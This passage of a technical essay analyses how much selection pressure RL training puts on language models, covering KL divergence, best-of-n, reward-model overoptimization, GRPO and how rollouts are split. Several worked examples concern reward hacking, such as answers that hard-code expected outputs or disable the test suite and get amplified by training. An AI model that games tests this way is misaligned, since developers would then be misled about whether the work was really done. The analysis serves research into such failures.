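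The same calculation works for any trait of an answer, such as its length. The trait's average changes at a rate equal to its covariance with reward, so training selects for traits that tend to accompany a high score. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives the general version, the Price equation, which has separate terms for selection and mutation, and shows that mean fitness is guaranteed to rise only without mutation. A language model has something that resembles mutation, because its answers share the same weights, and an update that raises the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of others that the trainer never scored.

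### From small steps to a finished policy

Dividing the replicator equation by π(y) shows that the logarithm of an answer's probability rises at the rate r(y) − r̄. The average r̄ is the same for every answer, so it drops out of any comparison between two of them. After a cumulative step t, which is the size of the steps multiplied by their number, the policy is

π_t(y) = π₀(y) exp(t·r(y)) / Z,

where π₀ is the starting policy and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one answer scores a point more than another, training has multiplied its relative odds by eᵗ. In this idealised case, t measures the pressure applied.

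The number means little unless the rewards have a known scale. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling t, and it quadruples the variance. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore normalise rewards before comparing reward models in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*

A KL penalty leads to the same formula. Suppose the trainer maximises the average reward minus a penalty of strength 1/t on the KL divergence from the starting policy. A little rearrangement gives

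E[r] − (1/t) KL(π‖π₀) = (1/t)[log Z − KL(π‖π_t)].

Only the last term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π_t. A weak penalty corresponds to a large t. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) uses this rearrangement to describe penalised RL as approximating a target distribution. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) describes that target as the result of updating the starting model on the evidence in the reward. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) had already matched the replicator equation with Bayesian updating term by term.

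The cumulative step measures what the trainer has done so far, while the penalty determines where the run would end if it continued long enough. A run with a very weak penalty has therefore applied little pressure if it stops after ten updates.

### A pass/fail example

Suppose the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and that the policy starts with a success rate of p₀. Every passing answer gets the factor eᵗ and every failing one gets the factor 1, so the success rate becomes

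p_t = p₀eᵗ / (1 − p₀ + p₀eᵗ).

With p₀ = 10% and t = 2, eᵗ is about 7.39, and the new rate is 0.739/1.639, or about 45%. Matrenok and colleagues give the same formula with a penalty of 1/2 in place of t = 2. Within the passing answers the relative probabilities haven't changed, and the same is true within the failing ones. The KL divergence therefore depends only on the two success rates:

0.45 × log(0.45/0.10) + 0.55 × log(0.55/0.90) ≈ 0.41 nats.

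| Cumulative step t | Success rate | Growth in success rate per unit of t | KL from the start, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.09 | 0 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 86% | 0.12 | 1.58 |
| 8 | 99.7% | 0.003 | 2.28 |

The KL divergence levels off because it cannot exceed log(1/0.10), about 2.30 nats, which it would reach if every answer passed. Doubling the pressure from t = 4 to t = 8 raises it by less than half. How far the policy moves also depends on the initial pass rate. If only one answer in a thousand passes at first, t = 2 raises the rate to 0.73%, and the KL divergence is 0.008 nats. That is about one-fiftieth of the divergence that the same pressure produces when one answer in ten passes at first.

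These formulas don't include the number of weights or the length of the answers. Suppose a second policy has ten times as many weights and writes answers twenty times as long. Sampling and training on each answer takes about 200 times as many operations, or more if attention is a large part of the work. But if this policy also starts with a 10% success rate, a step of t = 2 raises it to the same 45%, with the same 0.41 nats. Size and length can still matter indirectly, since a larger model may start with a higher success rate, and the trainer may need more rollouts to estimate a step of a given size.

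Suppose that, in this example, 8% of the original answers pass because they solve the problem and 2% pass because they hard-code the expected outputs. At t = 2, genuine solutions make up 36% of all answers and hard-coded ones 9%. Training has multiplied both shares by 4.5 because both kinds of answer pass the tests.

### Where real training departs from the ideal

Most trainers do not use a natural gradient, so the factor π(y) stays in their updates. For a policy with only two answers, one right and one wrong, lowering the starting success rate from 10% to 0.1% makes initial progress 90 times slower under the replicator equation and about 8,100 times slower under the ordinary gradient, which includes this factor. Hennes and colleagues proposed a one-line change to the training procedure that removes the factor.

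Ordinary gradients can also favour one answer over another that scores equally well, whereas in the idealised formula two answers with the same reward keep the same relative odds. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) proved that when ordinary gradient ascent is applied to a mixture of fixed policies and several share the highest reward, those that start with more weight pull further ahead. Some of the change in a trained model's behaviour may therefore come from how common a behaviour already was rather than from a difference in reward.

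Razin and colleagues proved a weaker link between variance and speed for a general language model trained with a policy gradient. The time needed to raise the reward by a set amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance falls a thousandfold, this minimum time rises tenfold, whereas in the idealised equation initial progress becomes a thousand times slower. Training may take much longer than the minimum. In their experiments, on models of up to 8 billion weights, low variance also slowed training.

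Selection pressure in GRPO varies between prompts because the original version divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the prompt's scores. At a success rate of 10%, the standard deviation is 0.3, so a passing answer has an advantage of 3 instead of 0.9. At 0.1%, the advantage is about 32 instead of 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows that with pass/fail rewards, the success rate under an idealised GRPO follows a recursion that depends on the reference model's success rate. The recursion has at least one fixed point and often several, so the strength of the KL penalty alone does not determine the final success rate.

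Developers can also vary the pressure on purpose. Matrenok and colleagues show that training for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers succeeds, is equivalent to ordinary training with a KL penalty that is weaker on hard prompts and stronger on easy ones. The table uses their equation with k = 4 and a nominal penalty of 1/2.

| Starting success rate | Ordinary training: t | Final rate | Training for pass@4: effective t | Final rate |
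|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 7% | 3.5 | 24% |
| 10% | 2 | 45% | 1.8 | 40% |
| 50% | 2 | 88% | 0.5 | 61% |

A single penalty setting thus makes the effective pressure differ sevenfold between the hardest and easiest of these prompts. Matrenok and colleagues obtained this effect with only one generated answer per prompt during training. Their method matched one that trains on groups of answers, using a fraction of its rollouts, but they first had to sample from the reference model to estimate how hard each prompt was.

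### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling takes no training steps, so it has no t, but its movement has a simple formula. If n independent answers have different scores and the selector keeps the highest, the KL divergence from the original policy is

log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original policy can be calculated from how answers rank by score. Let u be the fraction of the policy's answers that score lower than a given answer. For a random answer, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density over the selected answers. Since log u averages −1/n for them, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and about 4.5 for n = 256.

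The derivation assumes that ties almost never happen, which is reasonable for a reward model that gives finely graded scores. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists the expression as an upper bound on the divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) includes cases where the exact divergence levels off.

Pass/fail rewards badly violate the assumption. With a 10% success rate and random choice among ties, best-of-16 passes 81% of the time and has a divergence of 1.4 nats, compared with the formula's 1.8. Best-of-256 almost always passes, and its divergence is 2.3 nats, half of what the formula gives. Using the formula to measure selection against a test suite would overstate how far the policy had moved.

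### Why reward follows the square root of KL

For small steps, the replicator equation predicts how reward and KL divergence are related. If σ² is the variance of the reward, the average reward rises by about tσ² and the KL divergence by about t²σ²/2. Eliminating t gives

gain ≈ σ√(2·KL).

Reward rises fastest per unit of KL divergence when the model first moves away from its starting point, and doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. This is why researchers usually plot reward against the square root of KL.

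*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, which tested how far one can optimise against an imperfect reward model before the answers get worse. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of these to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

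The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n
- d(α − β log d) for PPO

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly that gain diminishes. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The PPO curve is purely empirical and cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

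Larger proxy models gave better gold scores, and β fell smoothly as they grew. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the policy made less difference than one might expect. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion weights reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold. The larger policy started out better and gained less. Two sizes provide only weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the idealised formulas, which do not include the number of weights.

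PPO used far more KL than best-of-n for similar gains. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n, while PPO's grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The policy π_t has the highest possible average reward for its KL divergence, so a method that needs more KL to reach the same proxy score must be changing the policy partly in ways that the proxy does not reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO eventually reached a higher gold score. They suggested the proxy score as another measure of optimization, since training directly raises it.

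### What later work changed

The PPO curve also fits results from other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested it on DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The curve had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL.

Aouad and colleagues filled in the role of the preference data. In their model, true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and no policy with a KL divergence of at most K can gain more than

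σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and p is the chance that any given answer suits the prompt. A divergence of 1.8 nats allows a gain of at most 1.9 standard deviations, and 4.5 nats allows 3.0. Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, moving the policy further no longer raises the limit, because the comparisons cannot identify any better answers.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data by training proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-weight gold model. The peak gold reward grew with the square root of log M, and this form accounted for about 95% to 99% of the variation. With noisy labels and the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted slightly better. They trained no policies and instead applied best-of-n and the exponential formula to pools of 8,192 existing answers per prompt, so their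 results don't measure the extra KL that a real trainer uses.

Their limit also depends on how the rewards are distributed. In the pass/fail example, the reward's standard deviation is 0.3 at the start and the divergence is 0.41 nats, so the formula gives a maximum gain of 0.27, but the actual gain was 0.35. A reward that is usually 0 and occasionally 1 is far from normally distributed, and a small divergence can then produce a larger gain than the formula gives.

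In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used language models as judges to train policies in creative writing. The judges compared fresh pairs of stories from the policy, which then learned from the preferences through DPO. A larger model trained on Reddit votes served as the gold evaluator. In one run, a policy with 4 billion weights rose to a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. Both results resemble those of Gao and colleagues, but Raychev and colleagues also found that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test set did not reliably predict how good a policy it would train. Their gold evaluator agreed with the votes on 79% of pairs of human stories, but they did not establish that it was as reliable on stories written by trained policies.

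### What a KL figure can hide

The KL divergence includes drift that has nothing to do with reward. Suppose a policy opens 1% of its answers with a certain phrase, and training raises this to 100% although the phrase never affects the score. That change alone adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, to the KL divergence, slightly more than the formula gives for picking the best of 256 answers. This is one reason Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare optimization between methods. PPO and best-of-n can have the same KL divergence after very different amounts of selection.

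Small KL values can be just as misleading. If training raises the rate at which a policy disables the test suite from one answer in 10,000 to one in 100, the behaviour becomes a hundred times as common, but the KL divergence is only 0.036 nats, less than a tenth of that in the pass/fail example. If the behaviour appears on only 1% of prompts, averaging over all prompts shrinks its contribution by another factor of 100.

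Barzdukas and colleagues showed how much a model's behaviour can change within a modest KL budget. They fine-tuned a model with a billion weights to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, with about equal probability. "Alice" answered correctly when the question was labelled A and refused when it was labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. They then ran RL only on questions labelled A, after which the model answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B.

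Going from an even mixture of two distinguishable characters to one of them takes only log 2, or 0.69 nats. This figure is idealised because the trained model was only approximately such a mixture. It is well below the 1.8 nats of best-of-16, yet the shift came with the complete loss of an ability the model had shown minutes earlier in training. The reward was never applied to questions labelled B, so it put no direct pressure on them.

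Every KL figure also depends on the starting point. Gao and colleagues measured from policies that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so their figures exclude whatever that stage changed. A developer who runs RL in several stages and resets the reference model each time can report a small divergence for every stage, even if the final policy is far from the original.

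## Does the compute spent on sampling track selection pressure?

Sampling compute tracks selection pressure reasonably well within one training recipe but poorly between recipes. Sampling more answers from the policy gives the trainer more differences in score to act on. But the same number of rollouts can produce strong, weak or no selection pressure, depending on how often the policy succeeds and how the developer divides the rollouts among problems and updates.

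### What the policy never writes

A score cannot favour an answer that the policy never writes. If a certain kind of answer has probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent rollouts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose a policy disables the test suite in one out of 10,000 answers. A group of 16 rollouts would have only a 0.16% chance of including this behaviour. A run of 16,000 rollouts, as many as in Gill and colleagues' retail experiment, would have an 80% chance. Sampling compute therefore limits which rare behaviours training can reinforce, whether good or bad.

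The limit is not absolute, because reinforcing one answer can also raise the probability of similar answers that the policy never wrote during training. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for new strategies in a model with 14 billion weights after RL on maths problems. The original and trained models each answered 240 questions 16 times per question, and a language model described the strategy behind each answer. In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a strategy that did not appear in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. On one coding problem, the original model compared pairs of items directly in all 16 answers, while the trained model used binary search in 11.

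This does not show that RL created those strategies. If the original model uses a strategy 5% of the time, it will be absent from 16 samples in 44% of cases. The average number of distinct strategies per question also fell, from 3.24 to 2.66, as one would expect if training mostly selects among strategies the model already has.

### Reward against compute in one recipe

Within a fixed recipe, reward rises with compute so regularly that developers can forecast it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL runs, mostly training a model with 8 billion weights on maths problems. Every 100 steps they measured its pass rate on 1,000 problems held out from training, and they fitted the results with the curve

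R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ).

Here C is compute, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, which used their own recipe, ScaleRL, and the fit closely predicted the next 50,000.

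Rearranging the formula shows how quickly the returns diminish:

(R − R₀) / (A − R) = (C / C_mid)ᴮ.

The left side is the gain already made divided by the gain still available. When B is about 2, as in one comparison that used ScaleRL, doubling the compute multiplies this ratio by about four. The model has made 50% of its possible gain at C_mid, about 80% at twice that compute and 94% at four times. More compute always increases the gain, but a doubling late in the run adds little.

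These results do not isolate the effect of sampling. Khatri and colleagues measured GPU-hours for the whole run, and in a fixed recipe the compute spent on sampling, scoring and updating grows together, so a similar curve would fit any of the three.

The relationship also varies between recipes. When Khatri and colleagues used 32-bit arithmetic in the model's final layer, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 without sampling more answers. The change made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model once they combined it with their other improvements. Running the generator continuously instead of in batches left the ceiling about the same, but the model approached it with less compute because fewer GPUs were idle. A larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the smaller model using a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute.

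Forecasts are also less reliable for tasks that differ from the training data. Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two runs and then continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The curves predicted maths scores and overall averages well, but were less accurate for coding and planning. Their experiments also show that the amount of sampling is a poor guide to what training favoured. They trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same maths problems, with about 1.6 million rollouts each, and the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside maths.

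### Dividing a fixed number of rollouts

A developer can spend the same sampling budget in very different ways. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, write the total number of rollouts as

C = P × n × M,

where P is the number of problems per update, n the number of rollouts per problem and M the number of updates. They used about 120,000 hours on H200 GPUs to find out which division works best. They trained three models, and for the main one they varied n from 8 to 2,048 and P from 32 to 1,024. They counted rollouts because developers cannot know in advance how long answers will be, but counting tokens led to much the same conclusions.

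The best number of rollouts per problem, n, rises with the compute budget and then levels off. Small groups improve the model faster at first but plateau sooner than large groups. On problems the main model initially solved 30% to 60% of the time, the best n levelled off at about 512. It was smaller on problems the model solved at most about 6% of the time. Large groups there spent many rollouts on problems the model almost never solved, so more frequent updates with smaller groups did better.

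With 32 problems per update, a budget of about a million rollouts (2²⁰) allows 4,096 updates at 8 rollouts per problem, or 64 updates at 512. Cheng, Xie and colleagues recommend a learning rate, which sets the size of each update, proportional to the square root of the number of rollouts per update. Under that rule, each update in the large-group run is nominally eight times as large as one in the small-group run. The cumulative step, the idealised measure of pressure, is the number of updates multiplied by their size, so it is eight times as large in the small-group run for the same sampling compute. Real optimizers rescale the gradient, and larger groups give a less noisy direction, so the true difference in pressure could be quite different from eightfold.

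On the easy set, training with more rollouts per problem mainly increased the share of problems that the model solved in all four attempts. On the hard set, it mainly increased the share that the model solved in at least one of four attempts.

The total amount of sampling also doesn't show how evenly a model improves across problems. Cheng, Xie and colleagues compared runs with 8 and 128 rollouts per problem at the same compute. Some problems in the easy set ended with a pass rate near zero, even though the model had initially solved them at least 30% of the time. An update that helps with one problem can undo progress on another. Larger groups of rollouts made the results more even, which may be why they worked better than a larger number of updates with smaller groups.

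### Sixteen times the samples for 2.7 nats

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest example of how slowly selection can grow with compute. Going from 16 to 256 answers takes 16 times as much sampling but raises the KL divergence only about 2.5 times, from about 1.8 to 4.5 nats. Each further increase of about the same size requires multiplying the compute by 16 again, so going from 256 to 4,096 answers adds only about 2.8 nats. An outsider who knows n can still put best-of-n runs in the right order.

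With pass/fail scores, extra samples may have no effect. If half of a policy's answers pass, 16 samples include at least one pass 99.998% of the time, and once one answer has passed, another 240 samples cannot raise the best score.

Sampling until an answer passes follows a similar rule. A policy with success rate p needs 1/p attempts on average, and the KL divergence between its passing answers and all its answers is log(1/p). A success rate of one in ten means 10 attempts and 2.3 nats. A rate of one in a thousand means 1,000 attempts and 6.9 nats, so 100 times the sampling produces three times the divergence. *Reuse your FLOPs* gives the general version, in which the divergence grows only with the logarithm of R, the maximum number of attempts the developer allows per problem.

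### Groups with equal rewards

As the median exercise showed, GRPO favours no answer in a group with equal rewards. The chance of such a group is easy to work out for pass/fail scores. If each of G independent answers passes with probability p, they all pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. These outcomes cannot happen together, so the chance of equal rewards is

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

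| Success rate | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | Almost 0% |

Sampling takes the same compute in every row if the answers are equally long. With eight answers per problem, over nine tenths of that compute produces no selection at a success rate of 1%, compared with under one hundredth at 50%. Increasing the group from 8 to 64 answers takes eight times as much sampling. This raises the chance of a useful group from 8% to 47% at a 1% success rate, but makes little difference at 50%, where nearly every group was already useful.

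The formula has to be applied to each problem separately, because the average success rate over a set of problems can be misleading. A policy that always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half has an average of 50%, but the rewards within each group are all equal.

Equal-reward groups are common in real runs. Chen and colleagues trained GLM-5, a large open-weight model, on coding tasks with 16 rollouts per problem. On average, all 16 passed on 55% of the problems. During the run, tool calls rose from 20 to 51 and the responses at each turn grew much longer, so each rollout took more compute, but average reward stayed flat. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* reports that only 34% of groups had both passes and failures when the model had 0.6 billion weights, and 49% when it had 4 billion.

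A training run can also discard rollouts before comparing their scores. In another of Chen and colleagues' runs, with a 235-billion-weight Qwen model, the generator started more rollouts than the trainer needed and discarded the unfinished and failed ones once the batch was full. It discarded 60% of the rollouts it started and used three times as much compute as the trainer.

An equal-reward group can still change the weights in some recipes. A penalty on KL divergence and a bonus for varied output both act on every rollout, whatever its score. Cheng, Xie and colleagues found that these terms made training on hard problems unstable, and removed them. PPO's critic can also cause an update. If it predicts a 30% chance of success and all eight answers fail, each has an advantage of about −0.3 by the end, and the update makes all eight less likely. This selects against the sampled answers as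 a whole but favours none of the eight over another.

### One bit per episode

The philosopher Toby Ord argues more generally that long rollouts teach a model very little for the compute they take (*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). A pass/fail score provides at most one bit of information, which is the amount in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. This limit is the same whether the episode took a hundred tokens or a million.

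In pretraining, by contrast, the model learns from every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a model that has already learned a lot can partly predict the next token. Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining. He compares this with two kinds of RL:

- Reasoning models write more than 10,000 tokens per problem, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token.
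- Agents on long tasks may write a million tokens per episode, which gives less than one bit per million tokens. The million is his guess, based partly on an evaluation that allowed OpenAI's o3 model 16 million tokens per task, including input.

He concludes that moving from pretraining to RL reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Steven Byrnes's argument about information per GPU-hour has the same basis.

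Ord cautions that these numbers are ceilings, and that a model may learn less in either kind of training. Scores with more than two levels can provide more than one bit, although he doubts that a model could use more than a few bits. Information also differs in value. Whether a solution worked is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board rarely matters.

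He also notes that a score provides a full bit only when the policy succeeds half the time. In general, it provides

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits on average, which is 0.47 at a success rate of 10% or 90% and 0.08 at 1% or 99%. The scores that provide little information are the same ones that tend to produce equal-reward groups.

The argument is a convincing reason not to treat sampling compute as a measure of feedback. If episodes become 100 times as long, sampling takes at least 100 times as many operations, but each episode still provides at most one bit of feedback. In the retail experiment, sampling and updating on 16,000 rollouts took 4.6×10¹⁹ operations. If each rollout got only a pass or a fail, the scores together contained at most 16,000 bits, or two kilobytes.

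A larger weight update raises selection pressure without adding any information to the feedback, so a ceiling on information does not measure that pressure. Pretraining provides several bits per token but applies no pressure toward high-scoring answers, because nothing scores the answers. Ord's ratio of up to a million to one compares how much a model could learn in each stage, so it does not show that RL has a millionth of the influence on what the model tends to do.

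A small amount of information can also change behaviour a lot. Choosing between two equally likely characters takes one bit, or 0.69 nats, as in Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment with Alice and Bob. Real training needs far more than one episode to make such a change, because each score concerns one answer and the updates are noisy. But two kilobytes would be enough for a great many such choices.

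Changing the scoring can raise the maximum number of bits each sample provides, without more sampling. If a verifier runs ten tests and reports how many pass, the score has eleven possible values and provides up to 3.5 bits. A process reward model that marks each of 20 steps as right or wrong could provide up to 20 bits. Reaching these maxima requires every outcome to be equally likely and, for the process model, the marks to be independent. A solution that goes wrong at step three will probably have wrong steps after it, so the process model would provide fewer than 20 bits.

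More detailed scores also make equal-reward groups rarer, but this doesn't necessarily help. The original GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so eight essays scored from 0.501 to 0.508 would get the same advantages as eight scored from 0.1 to 0.8, even if the small differences were noise.

Ord's best guess is that RL succeeds despite providing so little information because it makes models very good at the narrow tasks that developers train them on, whereas pretraining made them better at thousands of things at once. He expects fewer unplanned abilities as developers rely more on RL. Cheng, Huang and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation. Their Qwen model, trained with RL on maths alone, raised its success rate on BoxNet, a task outside maths, from 3.8% to 9.9%, but got worse at some other tasks. This shows that narrow training can improve or harm performance on other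 tasks, though one experiment at this scale cannot establish what happens in much larger runs.

### The same result from fewer rollouts

If many rollouts contribute nothing to selection, developers should be able to leave them out without harming the model. Several methods try this, with mixed success.

The simplest fix is to drop groups with equal rewards. This saves no sampling, because the policy has already written the answers, but it stops those groups from diluting the average over the batch. Khatri and colleagues found that it raised the ceiling in their experiments. They also permanently removed any problem once the policy had solved it at least 90% of the time, which saved sampling and raised the ceiling too. This rule gives up some usable feedback, since at exactly 90%, about four out of five groups of 16 would still contain a failure. It works because a problem that has become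 easy usually stays easy, and other problems offer more to learn.

*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2026) presents VIGOR, a method that chooses during each step which problems get more rollouts. It starts with two rollouts per problem, keeps the half of the problems whose scores vary most, and generates four more rollouts for each. It repeats this twice, each time halving the set and doubling the number of new rollouts per problem. Half of the problems end up with 2 rollouts, a quarter with 6, an eighth with 14 and an eighth with 30. The average is 8, the same as in the ordinary GRPO runs used for comparison.

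VIGOR uses the spread of scores because it bounds the gradient. With a pass scored +1 and a failure −1, a problem's contribution to the gradient cannot exceed a constant times the standard deviation of its scores. That standard deviation is 1 at a success rate of 50%, 0.6 at 10% and 0.2 at 1%. But two rollouts give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. At a success rate of 10%, the first two answers have different scores only 18% of the time, so VIGOR will often stop sampling a hard problem that would have produced a pass a few attempts later. Its savings in rollouts therefore come partly from changing which problems get selection pressure.

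Jiang and colleagues also tested GRESO, an earlier method that uses scores from previous passes through the data to predict which problems will be uninformative. With the same number of rollouts, it scored below ordinary GRPO on three of four models. A third method, PODS, generates a large pool of answers and trains only on those with the most varied scores. It needed 5.3 times as many rollouts as VIGOR to reach the same performance. These comparisons come from the developers of a competing method, but the PODS result makes sense because PODS has to generate rollouts before it can discard them.

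*Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* reuses old rollouts, keeping each for up to ten steps and favouring those with large advantages. If one answer in a group of eight passes, its advantage is seven times the size of each failure's, so replay concentrates on rare successes and rare failures. Each update uses all the new rollouts plus half as many old ones, so the method adds update compute instead of reducing sampling per step. With update compute held equal, the 4-billion-weight model trained with replay was still 0.75 percentage points ahead on competition problems, after seeing only 86% as many training prompts.

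The gains from replay depend on the implementation. Simpler versions that drew new and old rollouts from a single pool scored 0.8 and 1.8 points below ordinary GRPO on the largest of the three main models. With a 1.7-billion-weight model, keeping rollouts for 60 steps instead of 10 lowered the average score from 16.6 to 15.3, because the policy had changed too much since generating them. A single run with an 8-billion-weight model showed no gain.

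*Reuse your FLOPs* describes PrefixRL, a method for problems that the policy almost never solves. The developer first samples from the starting model until it produces one correct answer, then adds the beginning of that answer to the problem. The policy writes the rest, and the trainer updates only on that part. Training also includes the original problems, and what the policy learns with the prefix carries over to them. The prefix raises p, the success rate in the formula for equal rewards. If p rose from 0.1% to 30%, the chance that a group of eight had equal rewards would fall from 99% to 6%.

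| Method | Compute needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VIGOR on maths, 3 billion weights (Jiang and colleagues) | 2.3 times fewer rollouts to reach a target score | 37.9 at best, against 36.6 for GRPO |
| VIGOR on coding, 8 billion weights (Jiang and colleagues) | 1.49 times fewer rollouts to reach GRPO's final pass rate | 45.7% at the end, against 44.0% for GRPO |
| Replay on maths, 4 billion weights (*Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*) | The same number of new rollouts per step, and more update compute | 29.4 on average, against 27.8 for GRPO |
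| Prefixes on hard maths problems (*Reuse your FLOPs*) | Half the compute to reach the same training reward, including the initial sampling | Over three times the final training accuracy of fine-tuning followed by RL |

The 1.7-point gain from replay is weak evidence because it is smaller than the standard deviation of the three replay runs, which was 2.3. Smaller models gained only 0.6 points, but their results varied less. The evidence for VIGOR on maths is more consistent, since it had the highest average score on all four models when every method used the same number of rollouts.

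If reaching the same score takes the same selection pressure, each rollout in VIGOR's best maths result produced on average 2.3 times as much pressure as one in ordinary GRPO. This assumption is only approximate, because two policies can reach the same score after moving different distances from the starting policy. Stopping rollouts early in the retail experiment also saved compute, but the trained policy solved fewer test tasks, so some of the sampling it removed would probably have helped training.

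## Does the compute spent on scoring track selection pressure?

Scoring compute tracks selection pressure less closely than sampling compute does. The trainer receives one number per answer, and the same number produces the same update whether it came from a string comparison or from a judge that wrote a page of reasoning. Extra scoring compute can make the scores more accurate, which changes which answers training favours. How strongly training favours them depends on the scale and spread of the scores, and on how the trainer normalises them.

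### Scoring one 5,000-token answer

In the table, the policy has 8 billion weights and has written an answer of 5,000 tokens. Every reward model and judge also has 8 billion weights. The table excludes the prompt. GPU times are for the same chip as in the earlier examples, at 5% utilisation for writing text and 35% for everything else.

| Step | Language-model FLOPs | GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| String match or unit tests | 0 | 0 |
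| Reward model | 8×10¹³ | 0.2 seconds |
| Judge that writes 1,000 tokens | 9.6×10¹³ | 0.5 seconds |
| Judge that writes 5,000 tokens | 1.6×10¹⁴ | 1.8 seconds |
| Judge that compares pairs in a group of 8, writing 1,000 tokens each time | 6.2×10¹⁴ | 2.7 seconds |
| For comparison: sampling the answer | 8×10¹³ | 1.6 seconds |
| For comparison: updating on the answer | 2.4×10¹⁴ | 0.7 seconds |

Unit tests may run on a CPU for seconds or minutes, but they don't use a language model. A reward model's single forward pass uses as many operations as sampling the answer, but takes a seventh of the GPU time. A process reward model that reads the finished solution once and scores every step uses the same amount of both.

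A judge that writes as much as the policy did takes twice as many operations as sampling. Comparing every pair of answers takes far more. With eight answers, there are 28 pairs, or 3.5 comparisons per answer, and the judge reads two answers for each comparison.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies of 4 to 8 billion weights against judges of this kind. They used 32 GPUs for the judges and another 32 for sampling and updating combined. Training took roughly six times as long on the same hardware when the judges compared pairs of answers instead of scoring single ones.

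### Identical scores, identical updates

Suppose that, in the median exercise, a judge model with 8 billion weights replaces the tests, writes 1,000 tokens about each 500-token function and produces the same eight verdicts as the tests. Scoring then takes 1.9×10¹⁴ operations, as many as the update, but the advantages, the gradient and the new weights are the same as before.

Extra scoring compute affects selection pressure only if it changes the scores. If a checker passes 95% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones, right answers score 0.80 more than wrong ones on average, compared with 1 for a perfect checker. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses GRPO and concludes that accuracy rises as long as right answers get higher normalised scores on average than wrong ones, and that it rises in proportion to the gap.

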